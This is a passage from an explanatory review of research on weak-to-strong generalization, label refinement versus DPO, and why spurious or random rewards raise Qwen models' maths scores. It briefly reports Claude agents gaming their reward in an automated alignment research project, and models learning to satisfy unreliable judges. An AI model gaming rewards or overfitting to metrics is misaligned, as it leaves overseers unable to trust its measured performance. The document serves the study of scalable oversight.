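All of these gains depend on errors that are hard to copy. To test this, Burns and colleagues ended every question with the supervisor's opinion ("I think this is correct" or "incorrect") and asked the student for its own answer, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In a separate test on science questions, they kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of error.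 The student hardly improved on the supervisor's answers when it could compute them exactly from its own features. It did much better when the same number of labels were flipped at random, as expected if random errors cancel out.

This is a serious limit if the supervisors are people. A language model becomes good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, by learning from human writing. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results.

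### Why an error can be hard to fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) attributes the gain to the difficulty of copying the supervisor's mistakes without making others. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the CUDA example.) The supervisor in the paper's example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. The rule mislabels "It's incredible how dull this film is" as positive. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on these two words, in which case it gains nothing. Copying the mistake is harder for a student that works from the output of a pretrained model, which places sentences with similar meanings close together. "It's horrible how dull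 this film is" is close to the first review, and the rule labels it correctly. To copy the mistake, the student has to either treat the two reviews differently, which its representation makes difficult, or get both wrong.

The condition that makes this work is called expansion. In plain words, the wrongly labelled inputs must have enough neighbours with correct labels. To state it exactly, take all reviews that are truly negative, and let G be those with correct labels and B those with wrong ones. For a set U of reviews in G, let N(U) be all the neighbours of its members. Expansion with constant c requires

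P(N(U) | B) > c × P(U | G)

for every set U that is larger than some minimum and on which a possible student could be right. So if U contains half of G, its neighbours must include more than c/2 of B.

The consequence follows in a few lines if the student always gives neighbours the same answer. Let u be the share of G that it gets right and v the share of B. Being right on a review in G makes it right on all the neighbours in B, so v is at least cu. Now let α be the supervisor's error rate. With two possible answers, the student disagrees with a label either because it is wrong on a review in G or because it is right on one in B:

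disagreement D = (1 − α)(1 − u) + αv

true error E = (1 − α)(1 − u) + α(1 − v)

Subtracting one from the other gives

E = D + α(1 − 2v)

The student is more accurate than its supervisor when E < α, or equivalently when D < 2αv. Fitting the labels well keeps D small, and expansion keeps v large. The published theorem replaces v with its guaranteed minimum, which gives E ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2), and adds a term for inputs on which the student treats neighbours differently. Without expansion, the bound is only E ≤ D + α, which never guarantees an improvement.

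Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan checked this on reviews from the film website IMDb, using language models to write the paraphrases that served as neighbours. The outcome differed between the two classes:

| True class | Supervisor's error | Estimated c | Student's disagreement | Predicted limit on error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

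The student removed most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. On reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, its error rates were 16% and 29%, far better than guessing. These results come from only one dataset, and the estimate of c comes from a shortcut that could miss the worst case. But the theory correctly predicted which class would improve. It also gives an overseer something concrete to check about an unseen error, namely whether the student's representation places the affected cases next to cases that the supervisor gets right.

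Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result about the size of the gain. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels. The student improves on the supervisor by at least this amount.

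Suppose a taxi costs 2 pounds per kilometre. A supervisor guesses the fares for 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometres as 3, 3, 5 and 9 pounds, when the correct fares are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Her errors are systematic, since she overestimates the shortest and longest rides and underestimates those in the middle. A student that can only draw straight lines picks the line closest to her four guesses, which is exactly 2 pounds per kilometre. Her average squared error is 1, the misfit (the average squared difference between her guesses and the student's line) is also 1, and the student's error is 0. If she instead guesses 1 pound too much for every ride, a straight line fits her guesses with a misfit of 0, and the student copies her error in full.

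The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor but several things about the student. The functions the student can choose from must form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a model's last, linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and the student must find the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over all inputs, not just over a sample. Because the student is the point in this convex set closest to the supervisor, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. A second theorem covers finite samples and sets that only nearly contain the truth, but it adds error terms.

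The result is attractive for oversight because a designer can measure the misfit without any correct labels. But she needs correct labels to confirm that the student's set contains the truth, and if it doesn't, disagreement is little evidence of improvement. The student disagreed with 29% of the labels on the positive film reviews and gained nothing, although that was a classification task, which the theorem doesn't cover.

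Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find three ways a student can outperform its supervisor in simple models. In one, both learn a linear rule by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to limit how closely the rule fits noise in its training data. A supervisor whose penalty is too small learns some of that noise, and the student's own penalty can reduce how much of it the student picks up. The supervisor's best penalty is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in its training labels, d the number of features and n the number of examples. If the supervisor's penalty is at least this large, no student can beat it this way. If it is smaller, a student with more examples than features can always beat it by using a small enough penalty, while a student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, which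 may not exist.

A student can also beat a perfectly tuned supervisor if the student's penalty suits the task better, perhaps because pretraining has shaped it well. In the remaining route, which seems closest to what happens in language models, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns that part from the supervisor and already has the hard part from pretraining. For example, someone who knows little French could teach a fluent speaker that the job is to mark insulting sentences, even though the teacher would miss the subtler insults.

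### What the student already knew

In the French example, the labels indicated which of its abilities the student should use, which is elicitation. Burns and colleagues interpret their results the same way, writing that the supervisor need not teach the student anything new. Their language tasks provide good evidence for this. On many of the datasets, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as training them, and similar questions had probably appeared in the pretraining text. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a recent theoretical paper, includes the phrase "feature elicitation from latent knowledge" in its title.

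Pretraining of this kind does not explain every gain. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise simple classifiers built on DINO models, which had learned from images without any class labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the images. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42, and a smaller one had a PGR of 0.58. Nobody could have prompted DINO to name the object in a picture, so that ability is new. But DINO had already learned the features that distinguish a spaniel from a terrier, and the students only had to learn which names went with them.

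Another of their measurements suggests that training on flawed labels also changes a language model's internal features, making the right answer easier to read from them. They used correct labels to train a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the model's activations. It was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on the weak supervisor's labels. The second figure was clearly higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

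Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that elicitation is only part of the explanation and that students also learn things their supervisors know and they do not. If so, a student should gain more from a supervisor whose errors differ from its own. To measure this, they compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

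similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

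They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks from 2023 using the confidence loss. The more similar the two models were before training, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this is because students have more to learn from supervisors that are further ahead of them. With the difference in accuracy held constant, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

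Goel and colleagues also trained each student separately on correct labels, to estimate what elicitation alone could achieve, and sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, and it cannot have got these answers by copying the supervisor. Where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That is plausible, because the students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, below the 79.2% of the supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks. But two training runs on identical labels also tend to differ on borderline questions, so some of the 42.2% may be ordinary variation.

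Similar errors also bias graders. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-form answers without access to the solutions, and the judges gave higher scores to models that shared their mistakes. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge that shares a model's misconception cannot detect the resulting error, and a reward from that judge will reinforce it. Across 130 models, the more capable models' errors were also more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If this trend continues, developers will find it harder to choose a supervisor whose errors the student doesn't already share.

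### Demonstrations and preferences under weak supervision

All of these experiments used labels, but developers of assistants usually train a model first on demonstrations (complete example answers) and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested both stages with unreliable supervisors. A small model wrote the demonstrations, and a classifier built from the same model chose between pairs of answers. The students had up to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries and instructions that included some unsafe requests. The queries came from the BIRD dataset, in which Zhu and Kang found many mistakes, so the accuracy figures for that task deserve some caution.

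Training on demonstrations gave results similar to training on labels. Every student outperformed the small model that had written its examples, but performed well below the level it reached with correct examples. For the preference stage, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. The main problem was the unreliable comparisons, because when the researchers replaced them with perfect ones on the mathematics task, DPO improved even students that had started from flawed demonstrations.

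Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during DPO. With a weak penalty, the model learned to satisfy the unreliable judge and became less accurate. A strong penalty prevented this but also prevented the large changes the model needed to unlearn the errors in its demonstrations. With perfect comparisons, weaker penalties gave better results throughout.

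Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to improve the demonstrations. The student writes its own answer to each question, and the unreliable judge compares it with the existing demonstration. If the judge prefers the student's answer, it replaces the demonstration. Ye and colleagues then train a new model on the revised set and repeat the process. This method beat DPO on all three tasks. The judge still makes mistakes, but as long as the replacements improve more demonstrations than they spoil, the next model learns from better data, and no penalty discourages it from moving away from the previous model's errors.

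Ye and colleagues also repeated the comparison with people, who wrote demonstrations and judged answers under time pressure for a 70-billion-parameter model. Refinement again improved the model and outperformed DPO. This matters because nearly all the other evidence on weak-to-strong generalization comes from small models standing in for people. However, people in a hurry make some errors that they would catch with more time, which differs from being unable to recognise the error at all. The experiments also tested only DPO, so they do not show that methods such as PPO or GRPO would fail in the same way.

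### Recent measurements of PGR

The models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier, and later groups have measured PGR on other pairs. The average accuracies that Goel and colleagues give for 2025 imply a PGR of about 0.46. The highest figure so far comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 used a chat dataset and two open Qwen models, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days adapting four of the most promising published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and produced a method with a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

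| Supervisor and student | Task | Method | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family, smallest and largest (2023) | 22 language datasets | Plain training | about 0.25 |
| The same pair (2023) | 22 language datasets | Confidence loss | nearly 0.8 |
| GPT-4 family, various sizes (2023) | Human preferences | Plain training | about 0.1 |
| 1–3 and 7–9 billion parameters (2025) | 15 language datasets | Confidence loss | about 0.46 |
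| Qwen, 0.5 and 4 billion parameters (2026) | Chat dataset | Published methods, tuned by people | 0.23 |
| The same pair (2026) | Chat dataset | Method found by Claude agents | 0.97 |

The rows do not form a trend, because each pair has its own gap to close and the tasks differ. The contrast between 0.23 and 0.97 is more informative because the models and data were the same, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working with a shared forum and an evaluation server, and its headline adds that the results then "vanished in production". In a technical post on the same project, Anthropic reports that the agents also gamed their reward in unexpected ways, and says the main bottleneck is designing metrics that agents can improve without overfitting to them.

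The result is also weaker evidence about unseen errors than the number makes it seem. The student learned from the weak supervisor's labels, but correct labels guided the search for the training method, because the agents used PGR to decide which methods to keep and nobody can calculate PGR without correct labels. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but set aside their largest model and about half of the language datasets until the end. An overseer who cannot recognise an error has no correct labels for the task she cares about, so she would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and then trust it on her own task without being able to measure whether it works.

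## What random and wrong rewards do to a model's scores

A weak supervisor knows something about the task, so her labels carry some information about the right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues tested rewards that were meant to carry none. They trained a language model on mathematics problems, assigning rewards at random in one run and rewarding only answers they believed to be wrong in another. The model's score on a standard test rose by more than 20 points in both runs.

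Neither result fits Rad and colleagues' equation for noisy rewards, in which the model improves only if J is positive, meaning that correct answers earn the reward more often than incorrect ones. If a coin toss decides the reward, J is zero, and training should not push the model in any direction on average. If only wrong answers can earn the reward, J is negative, and the model should get worse.

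### One model and five rewards

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that its developer, Alibaba, had specialised in mathematics. At each step of GRPO, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems. Shao and colleagues applied no penalty for moving away from the starting point. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. After 300 steps, its scores were as follows:

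| Reward | What earns a 1 | Score after training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a common answer believed to be wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | Luck, with a 50% chance | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the box for the final answer | 63.2% | 13.8 |

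The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reports all five gains. The abstract of the revised version, from February 2026, repeats the figures for correct answers and the coin toss.

For the majority vote, the untrained model answered each training problem 64 times, and its most common answer was treated as correct even when it was wrong. The wrong-answer run used the same votes, but Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the majority was wrong, so this run also trained on harder problems than the others. The format reward does not depend on the mathematics, and the model's standard prompt already includes an instruction to box the answer. For comparison, training on a single problem with its correct answer raised the score by 26.0 points.

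All five rewards raised the score within the first 50 steps. The coin-toss reward took longest to reach its full effect, with a gain of 15.6 points at step 150. The model with the format reward had gained 22.0 points by then but later lost some of that gain.

Besides a fair coin, Shao and colleagues tested random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and each raised scores by 15 to 20 points after a period of drift with no clear direction. A probability of zero changed nothing, because in GRPO a group has no effect if all its rollouts get the same reward. The result for 0.001 is remarkable because about 98% of groups then contain no reward, so on average only one of the 64 groups in each step affects the model. If one rollout in a group is rewarded, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each, whatever they contain.

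The gains were much smaller on new questions. Shao and colleagues also tested the model on the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, with 30 questions from each of two years. On the 2024 questions, the reward for correct answers raised the score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the wrong-answer and coin-toss rewards by 10.2 each. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after every model in the study was released, correct answers had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Differences below about 2 points may be due to chance on such a short test. Shao and colleagues suspect that the newer questions are less like the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigates whether contamination explains such results.

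### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four from Meta's Llama 3 family, and two versions of OLMo2, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with its training data. Both Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the coin toss. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with the correct-answer and majority-vote rewards, but the spurious rewards (format, wrong answer and coin toss) mostly had no effect on the Llama models or made them worse.

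Models from the same family tended to respond similarly, and smaller models gained less from the spurious rewards. Both patterns make sense if the gain depends on what a model learned in pretraining. Two Qwen models that had already gone through reinforcement learning barely improved under any reward, including rewards for correct answers.

These results cast doubt on other work, because many researchers had tested new kinds of reward mainly on Qwen models. A new reward that raises the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points has done no better than a random reward. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods, one of which sets the training labels by a vote among the model's own answers, and found that both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on other families. They recommend testing any new reward on several model families, with a spurious reward as a control.

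### Programs that the model cannot run

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference between model families to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run it. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and then supplied the output itself, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then worked out the exact answer, 3√13.

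The habit does not help every model. The last column below shows the results of a separate experiment in which Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in words | Effect of forcing Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% (28.0% in the text) | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
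| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| OLMo2-7B | none | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

The first version of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy when it answers in words as 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in the table. The 28.0% is probably right. The model answers in words 35% of the time, and its other answers are 60.9% accurate, so 28.0% gives the model's overall score of 49.4%, while 35.0% would give 51.8%.

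With the majority-vote, format and wrong-answer rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. With the coin-toss reward, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, the share rose sharply at first, then fell as the model became more accurate when reasoning in words. By step 150, this model used code in only 47% of its answers, less than before training.

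To find out how much of the gain came from the change of method, Shao and colleagues compared each model's answers before training and at step 150. They sorted the 500 problems by whether the model had used code each time, and calculated what share of the newly correct answers came from each group. On average over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems that had switched from words to code. The share varies widely, as one can work out from their counts:

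| Reward | Total gain at step 150 (points) | Problems that switched to code | Accuracy on these problems | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 72 | 27.8% → 77.8% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 119 | 23.5% → 80.7% | 50% |
| Wrong answer | 24.2 | 129 | 22.5% → 77.5% | 59% |
| Format | 22.0 | 152 | 23.7% → 78.3% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 15.6 | 142 | 23.9% → 69.0% | 82% |

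With coin-toss rewards, the model went from 34 to 98 correct answers on the 142 problems where it switched from words to code. On the 268 problems where it used code both times, it went from 164 to 155. It used code more often but showed no sign of getting better at it. The switch to code cannot explain why it also went from 15 to 31 correct answers on the 33 problems it answered in words both times.

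By contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate when it reasoned in words, and 93.9% of its average gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. These averages cover only the rewards that changed its method, so they exclude the coin-toss reward.

Spurious rewards can affect habits other than writing code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that they helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested, and that the model almost never wrote code on either, before or after training. Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as a case study, not a complete explanation.

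### Forcing and forbidding Python

The counts above show where the gain occurred, but not that code caused it. The model might use code mostly on certain kinds of problem, or the untrained model might also have switched from words to code on some problems if it had tried them again. Shao and colleagues therefore changed the amount of code directly.

Prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, about 70% of the gain from training with coin-toss rewards. This is strong evidence that the model already had much of the ability. The model is also unusually sensitive to prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that even placeholder text in mock Latin added 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in this and similar papers.

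Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its answers, and its score rose by at least as much as it had with the prompt. Other models gained little. Egashira and colleagues ruined a model's arithmetic by accepting any response that contained the same word, so rewarding the word helps only if the model then solves the problem.

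The opposite test combined a reward with a ban on code. A response earned a 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

- With the format reward, the gain disappeared.
- With the wrong-answer reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. On the AIME and the AMC (an easier competition), it persisted but was smaller.
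- With correct answers, the model still improved.

The format result suggests that this reward helped almost entirely by increasing the use of code. The wrong-answer result is more surprising, since 59% of that gain had come from problems where the model switched to code. Apparently the model could reach a similar score another way when code was no longer rewarded. The published comparisons do not include a coin-toss reward combined with a ban on code, so they don't show whether the coin-toss gain would also have survived.

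Training may also raise scores by reducing repetition. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves, though usually not in answers that contain code. Shao and colleagues tried giving a reward of 0 to any response in which some string occurred more than ten times, and 1 to all others. This raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and the AMC, but did little for other models or harmed them.

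Banning code helped some models that were bad at using it. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which used code in 98% of its answers, got worse when trained with the format reward or the wrong-answer reward alone. With the ban added, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-answer reward. The combined rewards were informative for this model because they favoured answering without code, which gave it more correct answers.

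### What a wrong answer key rewards

Unlike rewards assigned by coin toss, rewards based on a wrong answer key favor some responses over others. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. The model answers 14 in 40% of its rollouts and 12 in 30%, and in the remaining 30% it gives another number or never finishes. If the key lists 14, rollouts that end in 12 get no reward, so training makes the right answer less likely on this problem. But a rollout that ends in 14 may contain nine correct steps and one slip, while many of the unrewarded rollouts are rambling or incomplete. Rewarding 14 can therefore teach the model to finish a calculation and state a result, which helps on other problems.

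Shao and colleagues propose two explanations for why rewarding wrong answers can improve scores. Many of the wrong answers are close to the true values, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly correct. The reward also encourages proper formatting, because a response can match the answer key only if the checking program finds an answer in it.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote code far more often than it used any other method, although code made it less accurate. Training with a wrong key reduced its code use and raised its score, which supports the idea that a wrong key contains information about method. If the key had only strengthened the model's most common habit, code use should have risen. The same kind of reward increased code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which code works well. But a wrong key doesn't always favour the better method. In OLMo2-7B-SFT, only correct answers and majority votes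 reduced code use.

Another, less interesting explanation is that some of the "wrong" answers were correct. According to slides on *Spurious Rewards*, a few were variants of the correct answers that the program had failed to recognise. Zhu and Kang found the same flaw in the wrong answer key, and once they removed the flaw, the key worked no better than a format reward. They also trained on answers unrelated to the problems, to measure what a model learns from format alone.

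Their result weakens the claim that rewarding wrong answers helps a model nearly as much as rewarding correct ones. The gains still need explaining, since even a format reward raised the score by 13.8 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The effect of random rewards is even harder to explain, because they use no answer key that could have contained right answers by mistake. Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the model, while Chen and colleagues argue that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

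### One problem in words and in code

Switching to code can correct errors in problems such as converting 100 to base six. When Shao and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for "the base six equivalent" of 100, it wrote a program that repeatedly divides by six and collects the remainders. It gave the output as 244, which is correct because 2 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 100.

They then reworded the same question as a story about 100 objects and a number system with only the digits 0 to 5. The model correctly identified this as base six, but it wrote no code. It incorrectly wrote 100 = 2 × 36 + 0 × 6 + 4 × 1, calculated the right side as 76, and answered 204.

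Suppose that training with a coin toss leads the model to write code for the story as well, and that its answer changes from 204 to the correct 244. No reward ever indicated that 204 was wrong. The model could already convert numbers to base six before training, as it did when the question was worded more plainly, so training did not teach it this skill. By the definitions used so far, this is elicitation. The model may still make the same arithmetic error when a question leads it to answer in words.

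Code can also make an answer worse. For the number 999, the model's imaginary program returned 4323 instead of the correct 4343, but the model got the story version right in words. A stronger habit of writing code would turn that correct answer into a wrong one. The overall score rises only because this model is right more often with code than without it.

Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised the number of correct answers from 29 to 91 on the 103 problems that the model answered in words both before training and at step 150. Shao and colleagues take this gain, together with the later decline in code use, as a sign that the model learned something real from correct rewards. Of their results, this gain is the best candidate for error correction. But the coin toss also improved answers in words, on a smaller set of problems, so some of the gain may have come from better habits, such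 as finishing answers and avoiding repetition.

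## Why a reward without information can raise a score

If a coin toss decides every reward, each rollout has an expected advantage of zero, whether its answer is right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained about 20 points on MATH-500 from such rewards. A full explanation has to cover both what changes the model and why the change raises the score instead of lowering it. Most published explanations cover only one.

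### Zero on average

Coin-toss rewards change the model even though the average update is zero. Suppose the model writes four rollouts and the tosses give them rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the update makes the first and third rollouts more likely, whatever they contain. The opposite tosses would have produced the opposite update, so the two cancel on average. But training tosses the coins only once for each group, and the model keeps the resulting update. A group produces no update only when all its tosses match. With 16 rollouts, that happens in one group out of 32,768, so nearly every group changes the model.

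Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, work out what this does to the gradient, the direction in which one group's rewards push the parameters. For G rollouts and a fair coin,

average gradient = 0

covariance of the gradient = (1 − 2^(1−G)) / G × F

F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters would alter the probabilities of the model's own responses. The coin affects only the number that multiplies F. The model and the prompt determine F, and therefore the directions in which the parameters randomly move furthest.

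Random steps can also change the model's average behaviour, because probabilities are not proportional to parameters. Suppose that a single parameter controls how often a model writes code, through the usual logistic curve, and that the model now does so 10% of the time. One unit up takes it to 23.2% and one unit down takes it to 3.9%. The average of the two is 13.6%, so the expected use of code has risen although the average step is zero. If the model starts at 90%, the same two steps lower the average to 86.4%. For any smooth quantity f, with step size η and gradient covariance C, Mao and colleagues give

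average change in f ≈ ½ η² × trace(∇²f × C)

where ∇²f is the curvature of f. The result can be positive or negative. The optimiser can add a drift of its own, because it rescales each step according to earlier ones, and steps treated in this way need not average to zero even if the gradients do.

The claim that an uninformative reward leaves average behaviour unchanged is therefore only approximately true, and only for small steps. In the example, the drift makes rare outputs more likely, but nothing in these formulas favours correct ones.

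### Clipping

Shao and colleagues' own explanation for the coin-toss gains is clipping. GRPO often makes several updates with the same batch of rollouts. For each token it calculates the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and it maximises

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the rollout's advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a rewarded rollout gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in an unrewarded rollout gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

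Because the limits are relative, they allow likely tokens larger absolute changes. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the limit stops it, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so only its fall is limited, at 72%. If random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, this asymmetry could slowly strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

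When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards no longer reliably raised scores. However, Mao and colleagues point out that a few of those unclipped runs still reached high scores.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, a fair coin and groups of 16, and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some of their clipped runs got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training, and about 0.1% on average. They also showed mathematically that, in these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it.

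The bound compares sizes but ignores direction, so it is less decisive than it looks. Under random rewards the unclipped part points one way as often as the other, so over n updates it adds up to about √n times its usual size, while a correction that always pointed the same way would add up to n times its size. If the correction were one seventeenth as strong, its total would match the unclipped part's after about 17² ≈ 300 updates, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained. The runs without clipping are better evidence. Mao and colleagues add 55 runs in which no token's ratio left the permitted range in any of 27,500 updates, and they report that gains still occurred.

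Clipping affects the entropy of a model's outputs, a measure of how varied they are. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Scores improved in some runs of both kinds, so greater confidence can't be the general cause of the improvement. Clipping also keeps training stable. Without it, a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

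These experiments do not explain why Shao and colleagues' ablation came out differently. Results under random rewards vary a lot from run to run, so a handful of runs can easily favor either conclusion. The algorithm may still matter in some other way, as Oertell and colleagues' comparison of algorithms suggests.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. Suppose that n_c of the G rollouts for a problem are correct. A perfect grader gives each of them a reward that exceeds the group's mean by 1 − n_c/G, so the correct rollouts together receive n_c(1 − n_c/G) of centred reward. Chen and colleagues define the "damage" as the amount by which random rewards reduce this sum. They show that

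expected damage = n_c(G − n_c) / G

variance of the damage = n_c(G − n_c) / (4G)

With G = 16 rollouts, 8 of them correct, the expected damage is 8 × 8/16 = 4. With 14 correct, it is 14 × 2/16 = 1.75, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.66. This fits the experiments, in which models that started near 70% accuracy trained more smoothly than models that started near 50%.

But the formula treats correct and incorrect rollouts symmetrically, so a weak model with 2 correct rollouts out of 16 also has an expected damage of 1.75, and nobody expects it to be a good candidate for random rewards. A further theorem is meant to separate the two cases. It splits the damage according to whether the coins reward more wrong rollouts than they deny right ones, and shows that the share from cases where they do shrinks as the model improves. The total damage is still the same in both cases.

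A more basic problem is that the formula contains nothing that would raise a score. When a coin toss decides the rewards, the centred rewards of the correct rollouts average to zero, so the expected damage equals everything a perfect grader would have contributed. For a model with 14 correct rollouts, the damage is small because even a perfect grader would have contributed little. The formula may therefore explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they would rise.

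The experiments do support a link between a model's strength and its improvement. The Llama version trained on a stronger model's outputs gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When Chen and colleagues trained on past AIME problems, which are harder, that Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much over 20 passes through the data. A model's strength relative to the training problems seems to matter, but the damage formula doesn't explain why.

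### Contamination

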